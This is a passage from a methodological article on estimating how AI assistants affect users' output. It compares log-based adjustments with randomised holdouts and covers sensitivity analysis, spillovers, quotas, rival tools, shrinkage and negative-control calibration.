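Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom are roughly the number of people. If t is 35, which is overwhelmingly statistically significant, the robustness value is 29% with 10,000 people. With 10 million people it is only 1.1%, so a very weak hidden cause could account for the whole effect. Platforms often have samples this large, and the tiny standard errors that result do not reduce confounding.

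For outcomes expressed as ratios, analysts can use the E-value to measure how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the result. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) explains the method. For an observed ratio RR, the E-value is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)). Suppose a companion chatbot's users write about loneliness twice as often as matched non-users. The ratio is 2, so the E-value is about 3.4. A hidden cause could explain the whole gap if it were 3.4 times as common among the users and made such posts 3.4 times as frequent, but a cause weaker in both respects could not.

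Recent break-ups are an obvious candidate for a difference the logs miss. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that people interviewed for *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* often said they had turned to AI companions during periods of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. Suppose 30% of the chatbot's users and 10% of the matched group had been through a recent break-up, and that a break-up tripled how often people wrote about loneliness. Users would then write about loneliness only 33% more often than the matched group, so break-ups alone could not explain a doubling. A general worsening of loneliness before people tried the chatbot might explain it, since it could affect many more users and is much more closely tied to the outcome.

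Sensitivity analysis cannot establish whether a hidden cause exists. Analysts often judge how plausible one is by asking whether it could be stronger than the most important recorded covariate. Cinelli and Hazlett show that such informal comparisons can mislead, and provide a formal way to make them. Even the formal version gives limited reassurance in studies of assistants, because a deadline this week may well matter more than anything in last month's logs.

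### Could conversation text fill the gap?

Many users tell an assistant what they need and why, for example that they need help with a report due at five o'clock. The assistant's maker therefore has a record that Facebook's advertising researchers lacked. Software could classify millions of these messages, as Microsoft already does for its usage reports, and the analyst could then adjust for need and intent directly.

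The text of people's conversations is a weak signal of their circumstances. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) compared people's ChatGPT histories with their answers to a standard depression questionnaire. On average, 5.7% of conversations were about mental health for people who scored above the usual threshold for depression symptoms, and 3.1% for the others, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. If the shares followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the first group would have a higher share than one from the second only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

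The researchers did no better when they used only messages from the 14 days before the questionnaire. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations, perhaps because two weeks of conversations give a noisier measure. Messages can also describe somebody else's need. Tolmachev and colleagues found that one in seven conversations about symptoms and managing conditions was on behalf of another person, such as a child or an ageing parent.

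People who never used the assistant have no conversation text, even if better software could extract more from it for those who did. If an analyst includes this text in the propensity model, having a conversation perfectly identifies who is a user. Every score is then 0 or 1, and there is nobody to compare the users with. Writing that exists for both groups, such as emails, search queries or descriptions of assigned tasks, would avoid this problem, though reading it raises more serious privacy concerns. Conversation text is more useful for comparing groups of users, such as those who tried a new voice feature and those who kept typing.

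Timing is the other problem, because people write to an assistant after deciding to use it, and its replies influence what they write next. Someone might begin with a question about a spreadsheet, get a sympathetic answer and go on to talk about feeling isolated at work. If the analyst treats that later message as a sign that the person was already lonely, adjusting for it could remove part of the assistant's effect from the estimate.

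The product also changes what people write. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, the share of conversations about programming was 52% lower with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5, while the share about health was 33% higher and the share involving role-play 186% higher. Some of these differences may come from different users or a different period, but an analyst could easily mistake a change in the product for a change in users' needs.

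A person's first message to the assistant is less affected, because they write it before the assistant has replied. It can improve the sensitivity analysis, although it can't serve as an ordinary covariate because non-users have no first message. If 40% of first messages mention a deadline, and users mention every deadline they have, then deadlines can't be more than 40 percentage points more common among users than among non-users. With the earlier figure of three extra documents per deadline, the bias is at most 1.2 documents a week. A short survey of non-users could narrow this range further. If 15% of comparable non-users also had a deadline that week, the estimated bias would be 0.75 documents a week.

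## Changing products, spillovers and unrecorded outcomes

Even if a company recorded every deadline and task that leads people to open its assistant, and matched users with non-users perfectly, its estimate could still be misleading. The estimate would have no selection bias, but the assistant changes while people use it and some of its effects are not recorded. A randomised holdout also removes selection bias but has many of the same problems.

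### One name, several products

Anthropic publishes data on how people use its assistant, Claude. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, note that the releases from December 2024 to February 2026 span five versions of the underlying model, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. An estimate that covers such a period is an average:

average effect = Σ (share of use on version v × effect of version v)

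If the old version of an assistant added half a document a week and the current version adds two, the estimate is 1.5 when a third of the use was on the old version. A company deciding whether to keep the assistant needs the current version's figure of two.

This averaging affects both logs and holdouts. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated that command-line agents raised output by 24% between 5 January and 29 April 2026, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February. If the engineers who used Claude Code switched to the new model then, the 24% averages the effects of at least two products.

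*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers who have experience of trials that measure how AI affects people's performance. It concludes that a trial can stay valid if an update reaches everyone at once, although it then measures the effect of a changing product. Updates do more harm to a trial when people have different versions at the same time. Some updates are also hard to notice. One interviewee saw a model start refusing more requests while its name stayed the same.

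A model's release date does not reliably show which version people used. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), participants gained access to Claude Opus 4 halfway through the study, but only 11% used it. People who switch early may also be unusually keen, so comparing versions in the logs could reintroduce selection bias.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, tried to separate the effects of three model releases (Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026) at a software company that wanted to double its engineers' pull requests. The company's records showed who used AI tools but not which model they used. AI users did not clearly gain more than non-users after any release, but only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last one, so the estimates were imprecise. The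 researchers doubt that better records would have helped much, because developers were also gaining experience with the tools in those months.

Memory and personalisation also make the product differ between users. An assistant with a year of notes on someone's projects gives that person different help from what a new user gets, even if both have the same model. An analysis of logs that mark both people only as "users" treats these as one product. A holdout measures the average effect for the mix of new and established users the company has at the time.

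Some updates matter more than others. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) points out that a tutoring product's model and interface may change quickly while functions such as diagnostic feedback stay much the same. A company can randomise access to each upgrade and add the measured gain to its earlier estimate. This assumes the effects of successive upgrades add up, which they may not.

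### Using an assistant to meet a quota

In March 2025, a large medical-device company in China gave about 5,000 employees an internal AI assistant. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month, so the company required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month, with fines for repeated failure. For *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) had the text and time of every query.

Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. About 31% of queries either repeated one of the employee's earlier queries or were unrelated to work. Each workday accounted for about 3% of the month's queries in the first half of the month and 7% to 8% in the last few days before the deadline.

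A log-based study that counts queries would give a biased estimate of this assistant's effect. If each genuine query saved a minute and the other 31% of queries saved nothing, the average over all queries would be 41 seconds. The study could also overstate the effect. If salespeople close many deals at the end of the month, use and sales would rise together only because the two deadlines coincide.

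The company later cut the quota to 100, at different times in different branches. Gong and colleagues compared branches that had switched with those that had not. They estimate that the lower quota reduced use by 29 queries per employee per month, and that about 90% of the fall was in repeated or off-task queries. Salespeople's monthly sales rose by 7%. The branches did not switch at random and the sales data come from only eight of them, so the 7% is uncertain. But an analyst who related the change in queries to the change in sales would have concluded that the assistant reduced sales.

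A holdout under such a quota would still validly estimate the effect of the offer, but that estimate would include the effects of the quota, such as the time people waste meeting it. Dividing by take-up to get the effect of use would make little sense, because many "users" would only be filling their quota.

### When colleagues share the effects

At the software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. An engineer who never used AI could have had less time to code because colleagues were using it. Spillovers can also help non-users. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) notes that a researcher may receive a draft that a co-author has polished with AI, which narrows the measured gap between users and non-users.

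Suppose each member of a team writes ten documents a week, and the assistant lets its user write two more. The company gives it to half the team. Everyone might then write another half a document a week if they can reuse what their colleagues write with it, or half a document less if they have to check their colleagues' extra documents. These side effects would be twice as large if the whole team used the assistant.

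| | Users, half the team has it | Non-users, half the team has it | Measured effect | Everyone, whole team has it | True effect of a full launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues reuse documents | 12.5 | 10.5 | 2 | 13 | 3 |
| Colleagues check documents | 11.5 | 9.5 | 2 | 11 | 1 |

Comparing users with non-users gives an effect of two documents in both cases, but the true effect is three in the first and one in the second. Choosing the users at random doesn't correct this error, so an ordinary holdout has the same problem as the logs. Making the holdout smaller doesn't correct it either, because the few people without the assistant would feel almost the full side effects.

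The company can avoid this by randomising whole teams, so that everyone in some teams has the assistant and nobody in others does. It would then compare 13 or 11 documents with 10 and get the right answer either way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way people affect each other. If the company also gives the assistant to half the members of some teams, it can measure the spillover by comparing the other half with people in teams that have no access.

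Randomising teams costs precision because teammates share managers and deadlines. *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (2026), a study that randomised students in homework groups, gives this as a limitation. The number of people needed rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the team size and ρ is the correlation between teammates' outcomes. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so a holdout of 2,000 people is only about as informative as 1,050 people chosen individually. Spillovers between teams also remain, for instance when one team reviews another's code. A consumer assistant is harder still, because its users have no obvious teams.

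Analysts can compare whole teams in the logs too, but they then have to account for why some teams adopted the assistant and for colleagues' tendency to adopt it together.

Spillovers aren't inevitable. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a randomised trial of a healthcare chatbot for patients, found no significant change in how doctors who saw patients prepared by the chatbot treated their other patients.

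### Rival assistants

People in a holdout can open a rival's assistant in another browser tab. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees contrasted this with a drug trial, where the control group probably can't get the drug. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, notes that search engines increasingly include AI, so people may also use it without seeking it out.

As in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial, the comparison is then with whatever people use instead. If people who have the assistant don't also use the rival,

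holdout estimate = effect of this assistant − share of the holdout using a rival × effect of the rival

Suppose the assistant saves users three hours a week compared with no AI, a rival saves two, and 80% of the holdout uses the rival. The holdout estimate is 3 − 0.8 × 2 = 1.4 hours. That is the right figure for an employer whose staff would otherwise use the rival, but it is less than half of the three hours users save compared with using no AI. If only 40% of the holdout had used the rival a year earlier, the estimate would have been 2.2 hours then, even if the assistant was the same.

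This problem is worse in one company's logs, which count everyone who uses only a rival's assistant as a non-user. Many of these people may have turned down the company's assistant because they already had another. If 95% of the matched non-users use the rival, the log-based estimate is 1.1 hours, which differs from the holdout estimate even if the two comparison groups are otherwise identical.

Employers can sometimes see more of their workers' AI use than the assistant's maker can. At the company with the pull-request target, a label on AI-written code also covered work from tools that had no usage logs. Otherwise the company has to ask people which tools they used. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest an "amnesty" after a trial, when participants can admit to using forbidden tools without penalty. Asking random samples of the holdout and the matched non-users the same question would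 show how far the two groups differ in their use of other tools.

### Outcomes that leave no log

An assistant may teach someone a skill or make them less confident in their own work, and neither effect appears in a usage log. He, Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that pull requests also do not record design, meetings or mentoring.

Even within programming, the choice of outcome matters. The Cursor code editor's boost to output was short-lived, but He and colleagues estimate lasting increases of 30% in warnings from code-checking software and 41% in code complexity. A company that tracked only the amount of code would have missed both increases.

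An assistant can also change how people's work is recorded without changing the work. AI tools write pull request titles in a more uniform format than developers do, so sorting pull requests by title could show a change in the kind of work when only the titles have changed. If an assistant takes notes in meetings, people may create fewer documents but have just as many notes.

More activity can be a bad sign. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on Microsoft's news page that replaced a link to Outlook.com with one to a mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, apparently because people kept clicking it to try to reach Outlook.com. Similarly, someone who sends an assistant ten messages may have found it useful or may have been trying repeatedly to get one usable answer.

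These problems affect both methods, but they are easier to fix with a holdout. The company can survey or test random samples of people with and without access, and the comparison is fair if similar people in both groups respond. Without a holdout, a survey of users and non-users would need the same adjustment for selection as the logs.

### Privacy and the platform's mix of users

Gong and colleagues could identify the quota-filling queries only because the company kept the text of every query. Many companies record less to protect privacy. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial, for example, the logs contained no content. With only monthly totals, 200 genuine queries look the same as 200 copies of one question. Anthropic's public data show Claude use by occupation, so outside researchers can't link one person's conversations to what that person did next. Privacy limits affect a holdout less,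 because measuring the effect of access requires only each person's assignment and outcome.

A platform's users may also differ from the people a researcher wants to study. Yin and Ogut report that people in computer and mathematical jobs, who make up 3.4% of American employment, account for 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 52% of business ones. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations.

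Yin and Ogut used these data to measure how exposed each occupation is to AI, then estimated how exposure relates to employment. Switching from consumer to business conversations reversed the sign of the estimate. Reweighting to match the American workforce shrank the estimate by 93% with Claude data and by 42% with Microsoft Copilot data.

The same problem affects estimates of what an assistant does for its users. Suppose it saves programmers three hours a week and everyone else half an hour. If 32% of users are programmers, the average saving is 1.3 hours. If the share were 3.4%, as it is in the workforce, the average would be about 0.6 hours. Reweighting by occupation corrects this only if food preparation workers who use the assistant resemble those who don't.

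A holdout has this limitation too, because it can include only people who use the platform. Short experiments narrow the group further, because they over-represent very active users and can miss people who don't visit during the test (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating for the Long Term*).

### Novelty and learning

People may try a new assistant out of curiosity and then lose interest (a novelty effect), or they may get better at using it (a learning effect). Sigerson and colleagues, who draw on a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities, cite a Pinterest experiment in which badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. They also cite Pandora, a music service, where the effects of changing the amount of advertising could more than double between two months and a year.

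The participants agreed that effects rarely change sign over time. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But the participants also warned that early results can be misleading for new products and radical changes, and an AI assistant may be either.

Studies of coding tools have found both patterns. Cursor's effect faded. At the company with the pull-request target, however, developers' output rose by an estimated 12% when they started using AI, and was 46% higher at the level of accumulated use they had reached by April 2026. Some of that growth may not come from learning, because developers who produce more code also accumulate AI use faster.

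Logs often cover years, but comparing long-standing users with new ones is not a fair test of learning. At the same company, early adopters were already much more productive than their colleagues before they had AI. People who found the assistant useless may also have stopped using it, leaving only satisfied people among the long-standing users.

A company can instead randomise when people get access, a design that Google researchers proposed in 2015. Suppose one random group gets the assistant in January, another in June, and a third not at all. In June, the January group writes 12.5 documents a week, the June group 11, and the group without access 10. The effect on new users is 11 − 10 = 1 document, and five months' experience adds 12.5 − 11 = 1.5. If the January group wrote only 10.5 documents, experience would have reduced the effect by half a document, which would suggest that the novelty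 had worn off.

One such comparison gives only the net effect of novelty and learning. The company can trace how the effect changes by starting groups a month apart. A fall in the first few weeks followed by a steady rise would suggest that novelty faded first and learning then increased the effect. If the assistant has a memory, part of the rise may also come from what it has stored about its users.

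Sadeghi and colleagues propose a simpler method, which applies difference-in-differences to just two random groups:

change with experience = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

where T and C are the average outcomes with and without the assistant, in an early period (1) and a later one (2). It is more precise because each group is larger. With six monthly periods and a correlation of 0.5 between a person's outcomes in different months, the staggered design's variance is 3.5 times as large.

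The two-group method is riskier for AI assistants, though. If a new model doubles the assistant's effect in March, the formula's estimate of learning will include that increase. In the staggered design, the January and June groups both have the new model in June, so the difference between them comes mainly from experience. Sadeghi and colleagues consider it rare for an effect to vary greatly with the season, but companies that make AI assistants should expect the assistants' effects to change whenever the model does.

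A four-week holdout measures the first four weeks accurately, but its estimate of the lasting effect could be too high if novelty is at its peak, or too low if people have not yet learned much. Sadeghi and colleagues usually recommend running an experiment for longer if the effect is still changing, but an AI assistant may change before the effect settles. METR (2026) published lessons from a randomised trial of AI in biology during which four new leading models came out.

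These are the verdicts for each problem, assuming that the analyst has already removed all selection bias from the logs:

| Problem | Log-based estimate | Randomised holdout |
|---|---|---|
| New versions and memory | Damaged: averages over different products | Damaged in the same way |
| Quota-driven use | Damaged: counts filler as use | Effect of access is valid but includes the quota |
| Spillovers | Damaged | Damaged, unless whole teams are the unit |
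| Rival assistants | Damaged: labels rivals' users as non-users | Valid only as a comparison with the next best tool |
| Unrecorded outcomes | Damaged | Damaged, but surveys of both groups can help |
| Privacy limits | Damaged: hide what people used the assistant for | Little damage |
| Platform's mix of users | Applies only to similar users | Applies only to similar users |
| Novelty and learning | Damaged: mixes new and experienced users | Damaged if short; staggered starts help |

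## Correcting log-based estimates with a small holdout

In the documents example, the adjusted logs gave an effect of 1.75 documents a week and the holdout gave 1.0. Suppose the company then releases a new version to everyone, with no holdout, and the same analysis of the logs gives 3.0. It could use the old holdout to correct this figure in either of two ways:

additive correction: 3.0 − (1.75 − 1.0) = 2.25

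proportional correction: 3.0 × (1.0 ÷ 1.75) = 1.71

The corrections differ by half a document because they make different assumptions about how the bias carries over. The additive correction is right if, without the assistant, users would still write 0.75 documents more than matched non-users, however good the new version is. This is plausible if the same kinds of people use it for the same reasons. The proportional correction is right if the bias grew in proportion to the effect. For instance, a busy season that raised every figure by 71% would raise the bias from 0.75 to 1.29 and the true effect from 1.0 to 1.71.

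If the new version had to add two documents a week to justify a higher price, the company would buy it under one correction but not the other. Both corrected estimates are also subject to the holdout's sampling error. With 2,000 people in the holdout, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.7 to 2.8 documents a week for the additive correction and 0.9 to 2.6 for the proportional one. Neither interval accounts for the possibility of having chosen the wrong correction.

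A second holdout, from another past version, might not show which correction is better. If the log-based estimate for that version were 1.2, the additive correction would predict a holdout result of 0.45 and the proportional one 0.69. The difference of 0.24 would be too small to detect with a holdout whose standard error is 0.25.

Some advertisers keep reusing a single ratio from one experiment, but the correct ratio can differ between industries. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) reports how far last-click conversions overstated the true effect of advertisements on Meta. These are purchases and other actions that Meta credits to an advertisement because the person recently clicked on it. They overstated the effect by a factor of 1.2 for e-commerce companies, 1.5 for retailers and 2.0 for travel companies. A travel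 company that used the e-commerce ratio would estimate that an advertisement caused 833 of 1,000 credited bookings, when it had caused only about 500.

### Letting the bias differ between people

Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, replace the single bias with a function of people's characteristics. For someone with covariates x,

τ(x) = ω(x) + η(x)

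where τ is the true average effect, ω is the difference between users and non-users in the logs, and η is the correction, which is the bias with its sign reversed.

The analyst first estimates ω from the logs, using any flexible method. Each participant's output in the experiment then gives a very noisy estimate of the effect. If half of the participants have the assistant, this estimate is twice the output for those who have it and minus twice the output for those who don't. Someone who writes seven documents with the assistant counts as 14, and someone who writes six without it counts as −12. These average to 1, the difference between seven and six. The analyst subtracts ω(x) from each participant's estimate and fits a simple function, such as a straight line, to the results. That function is the estimate of η.

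In the documents example, the log-based estimates of the effect were two documents for heavy writers and one for light writers. Suppose the holdout showed true effects of 1.1 and 0.7. The biases would be 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.75 because three-quarters of the users were heavy writers. If only a quarter of the new version's users are heavy writers, the average bias falls to 0.45. Subtracting that from the new version's log-based estimate of 3 gives a corrected estimate of 2.55 instead of 2.25.

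The method assumes that the experiment randomises use. A holdout randomises only access, so the company would first have to divide each group's intention-to-treat effect by its take-up.

Kallus and colleagues designed the method for experiments that leave out some of the people a company cares about. The logs cover everyone and can capture complicated differences in the effect, so the experiment only has to supply the correction. The analyst must assume that the correction has a simple form that also holds for people outside the experiment. This assumption is weaker than unconfoundedness, under which the correction is zero for everyone, but the analyst cannot use the experiment to check it for the people left out. If a holdout contains only junior staff, and managers open the assistant for different reasons, a linear correction fitted to the junior staff could make the managers' estimate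 worse.

Kallus and colleagues tested the method on 4,218 pupils from a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned children to small or regular classes. They created a biased dataset by removing the higher-scoring half of the pupils in small classes. They corrected it using a random sample of pupils from only rural and inner-city schools, then predicted effects for a group that included suburban pupils. The corrected estimates were consistently more accurate than estimates from either dataset alone. However, they had removed high scorers by the same rule in every kind of school, so a correction learned in one kind was likely to work in another. People's reasons for using an assistant may vary much more between groups.

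### Averaging the logs with a current holdout

A company may have a holdout for the current version that is too small to be precise. Rosenman, Basse and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators*, move the experimental estimate part of the way towards the log-based one:

combined estimate = holdout − λ × (holdout − logs)

When λ is 0 the company ignores the logs, and when it is 1 the company ignores the holdout. For a single effect, the value that minimises the average squared error is

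λ = V_holdout ÷ (V_holdout + V_logs + bias²)

where each V is a squared standard error. The logs therefore get more weight when the holdout is noisy and less when the logs are badly biased.

Even badly biased logs can improve the estimate from a very noisy experiment. In the documents example, the logs have a bias of 0.75. With a holdout of 2,000 people, the best λ is 0.10, and the typical error falls only from 0.25 to 0.24 documents. With a holdout of 300, the best λ is 0.39, and the error falls from 0.60 to 0.47.

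The company doesn't know the bias, though. Rosenman and colleagues show that the denominator equals the average squared gap between the two estimates, so they use the observed gap instead. With a single effect, this is unreliable because the gap can be small by luck. With several groups of people, the analyst can add the figures up:

λ = sum of holdout variances ÷ sum of squared gaps

Suppose a company estimates the effect separately for four equally important job groups. Each holdout estimate has a standard error of 0.6 documents, and the log-based estimates differ from the holdout estimates by 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 documents. The variances sum to 1.44 and the squared differences to 2.70, so λ is 1.44/2.70, or 0.53. Each group's corrected estimate is therefore just over halfway from its holdout estimate to its log-based estimate.

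Rosenman and colleagues prove that this method is more accurate on average than the experiment alone, but only with at least four groups, and more if some groups are much noisier or more important than others. The guarantee covers total error across the groups, so the estimate for any one group can get worse. It also assumes that the true effect in each group is the same for people in the logs as for people in the experiment. The method is therefore better suited to estimating an assistant's effect by job or country than its overall effect.

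The analyst can also work out how much hidden confounding would justify the chosen λ. If λ is justified only when unrecorded causes change people's odds of using the assistant by no more than 1%, it gives the logs too much weight. *Designing Experiments Toward Shrinkage Estimation* (2022) uses simulations to show that researchers can reduce the error further by planning the experiment with this averaging in mind.

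### Predicting the result from many past experiments

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer don't adjust user-level logs at all. They treat each past experiment as one row of data and train a model to predict its result from facts about the campaign. They then apply the model to campaigns without an experiment. In its simplest form, the model is

predicted effect = a + b × average outcome among people eligible to see the advertisement

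The full version uses a random forest. Its inputs include the campaign's budget and targeting, the share of people who saw the advertisement, and last-click conversions per dollar. The advertisement affects last-click conversions, which would make them an invalid covariate in an ordinary adjustment. The forest can use them because the experiments have already measured the effects, so its inputs only have to predict those effects.

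In the April 2026 version of their paper, Gordon and colleagues use 2,226 results from 998 Meta experiments. These include the experiments they had reported on in *Close Enough?*, where adjustment with more than 5,000 covariates usually failed. They measure accuracy by R², the share of the variation in true effects that the predictions explain, giving more weight to expensive campaigns. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than assuming the average effect for every campaign.

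| Prediction of extra conversions per dollar | R² |
|---|---|
| Last-click conversions, taken at face value | 0.19 |
| Model with campaign settings only | 0.35 |
| Also average outcome among eligible people | 0.46 |
| Also last-click conversions | 0.85 |
| All inputs | 0.88 |

Taken at face value, last-click conversions were a poor estimate of true effects, but they became the model's most useful input once it had learned how the two were related. A biased measure can be useful in this way if its relationship to the true effect is stable.

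The main drawback is that the method needs many experiments. With 50 results to learn from, R² was 0.37, and with 400 it was 0.72. R² was also lower for advertisers missing from the training data (0.72) than for known ones (0.87). Using only 2019 campaigns to predict 2020 ones reduced it from 0.81 to 0.60, even though all the experiments took place between November 2019 and the start of March 2020. Christmas shopping may explain part of that drop, but the result suggests that a learned relationship can weaken within months.

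These accuracy figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers calculated some of the model's inputs and the true effects from the same people's data. They expect the problem to be small because the experiments were so large. They also compared the decisions an advertiser would make if a campaign counted as a success when its return passed a set threshold. Decisions based on the model differed from those based on the experiment in 8% to 12% of campaigns, compared with 12% to 20% for decisions based on last-click conversions.

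Amazon's advertising business uses a version of the method, and Meta independently developed a similar one. A company with one assistant and one holdout would have only one row of data. A seller of office assistants could treat each customer firm as a row, but the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial had only 66 firms, with an average of 108 workers each. At that size, most of the variation between firms' results would be noise.

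### From a short experiment to a long-run effect

Companies can rarely withhold an assistant for a year, but their logs may cover several years. *Combining Experimental and Observational Data to Estimate Treatment Effects* (Athey, Chetty and Imbens, 2020) uses a short experiment together with records that cover a longer period to estimate a long-run effect.

"Combining Experimental and Observational Data to Estimate Treatment Effects on Long Term Outcomes" estimates how small classes affected eighth-grade test scores in New York. The city's records ran to eighth grade, but pupils weren't randomly assigned to classes. A randomised experiment in Tennessee had scores only up to third grade. In Tennessee, small classes raised third-grade scores by 0.181, while New York pupils in small classes scored 0.087 lower in third grade and 0.183 lower in eighth. The paper assumes that the two populations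 are comparable after adjusting for recorded characteristics, so the third-grade disagreement must come from selection, such as schools putting struggling pupils in small classes. It uses that disagreement to correct the eighth-grade estimate, which becomes positive.

One version of their method fills in the outcomes that the experiment ended too early to observe. In this made-up example, everyone in the experiment who gets an assistant uses it, and the company records whether each person's output in the first month is high or low:

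| | High output in month one, experiment | High output in month one, logs | Documents a week after a year, high starters | Documents a week after a year, low starters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 50% | 70% | 14 | 6 |
| Without it | 40% | 30% | 12 | 5 |

The last two columns come from the logs. On the logs alone, users average 0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 6 = 11.6 documents after a year and non-users average 7.1, a difference of 4.5. The corrected estimate uses the shares of high and low starters from the experiment. With those shares, people with the assistant would average 10 documents and people without it 7.8, so the long-run effect is 2.2.

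This correction assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics and the same first-month output under a given condition, whether they chose the assistant is unrelated to their later output. Athey and colleagues call this latent unconfoundedness. It would hold if people adopted the assistant because of a heavy workload whose effect showed up fully in their first-month output, but not if ambitious people adopted it and their ambition raised their output only later. *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (2022) addresses this kind of case, in which an unrecorded trait affects both short-term and long-term outcomes.

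The logs must also record the short-term outcome in enough detail. *What Should an Experiment Measure?* (Kawato, 2026) shows that the correction is biased if the logs contain only a rough version of that outcome, since people with the same rough score can still differ in whatever led them to choose the treatment. Kawato proposes that the experiment collect both the rough measure and a more detailed one, so that the analyst can learn how they relate. For example, an assistant's maker might record monthly document counts for everyone and also give participants in the experiment a writing test. The detailed measure should not have more categories than the rough one can distinguish.

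This approach needs further assumptions, and one of them failed when Kawato tried it on data from Job Corps, an American training programme. Once earnings (the detailed measure) were known, weeks worked (the rough measure) should not have helped predict later earnings, but it did. Without that assumption, the method gave a range that included both harm and benefit. The range became entirely positive only after Kawato added the condition that people in higher earnings categories have later earnings at least as high, on average, as those of people in lower ones, which was true in these data.

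The long records are also a problem when studying AI assistants. The relationship between output in the first month and output a year later is estimated from people who started with last year's version, so the corrected figure applies to a version that may no longer be available.

### Outcomes the assistant cannot affect

Without any experiment, a company can still estimate how wrong its logs tend to be by running placebo tests on many outcomes that the assistant cannot change, called negative controls. Schuemie and colleagues developed this kind of calibration for studies of medical records. The true effects are all zero, so the average of the estimates measures the typical bias, and their spread beyond sampling error measures how much the bias varies. If the average is μ and that spread is σ,

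calibrated estimate = original estimate − μ

calibrated standard error = √(original standard error² + σ²)

Suppose the log-based estimate is that an assistant raised output by 15%, with a standard error of one percentage point. If users average 6% higher than matched non-users on the control outcomes, with a spread of 4 points, the calibrated estimate is 9%, with a standard error of 4.1 points. The 95% interval widens from about 13% to 17% to about 1% to 17%.

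A good control outcome for an office assistant might be the number of new client requests each person receives in the first few weeks. The assistant doesn't send these requests, but a heavy workload would increase both the requests and the use of the assistant. If users receive more requests than matched non-users, the adjustment has missed a difference in workload.

This control would fail if the assistant helped people reply faster and clients responded by asking for more, because part of the difference would then be a real effect of the assistant. An outcome can also be too weakly related to the difference between the groups to reveal it. Users and non-users may visit the canteen equally often even though more users have a deadline, so canteen visits would wrongly suggest that the groups are comparable.

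Calibration assumes that the bias for the outcome of interest resembles the biases for the control outcomes, which is hard to justify with only a few controls. Because the true effect on every control is zero, the company also can't use the controls to tell whether the bias grows with the size of the effect, so it would still have to choose between an additive and a proportional correction.

### Randomly encouraging people to use the assistant

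If the company cannot withhold the assistant, it can randomly choose which users get a reminder, a tutorial or a more prominent button. The analyst then divides the difference in outcomes between the two groups by the difference in take-up, as in a trial whose control group gets some access.

Suppose a weekly email raises the share of people who use the assistant from 40% to 48%, and people who receive the email write an average of 7.18 documents a week, compared with 7.10 for the others. The extra 0.08 documents per person came from the extra 8% of people who used the assistant, so using it led them to write an average of one more document a week each.

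This estimate applies only to people the email persuaded to use the assistant, not to committed users or those who ignored the email. If it differs from the log-based estimate, the cause could be bias in the logs or a real difference between persuaded and committed users. The calculation also assumes that the email puts nobody off the assistant and that it affects behaviour only by changing whether people use the assistant (the exclusion restriction). General writing tips in the email would break the second assumption.

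Weak encouragement also requires a very large sample. If weekly output has a standard deviation of four documents, the company needs about 80,000 people in each group for a standard error of 0.25, which the earlier holdout achieved with 2,000 people. A sample that large is feasible for a large consumer product but not for most employers.

### Using the randomness in the model's responses

Chatbot responses are already partly random, because a language model can answer the same message in different ways. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) propose using this randomness to estimate how features of a response, such as friendliness, affect users.

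Ordinary logs are misleading about how the type of answer affects use. People with homework questions may get more factual answers than people asking about relationships and may also use the chatbot more, so factual answers would appear to increase use even if they had no effect. The researchers therefore record a response that the user could have received but didn't, along with the relative chances of showing that response and the one the user saw.

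In the simplest case, the system prepares two responses and shows one at random. The analyst keeps only the pairs in which one response is friendly and the other isn't, then calculates

effect = average outcome when the friendly response was shown − average outcome when the other was shown

Both responses answer the same message from the same person, so unrecorded needs and moods don't bias the comparison. If one kind of response is more likely to be shown than the other, the analyst weights each outcome by one divided by the probability of showing the kind of response the person saw.

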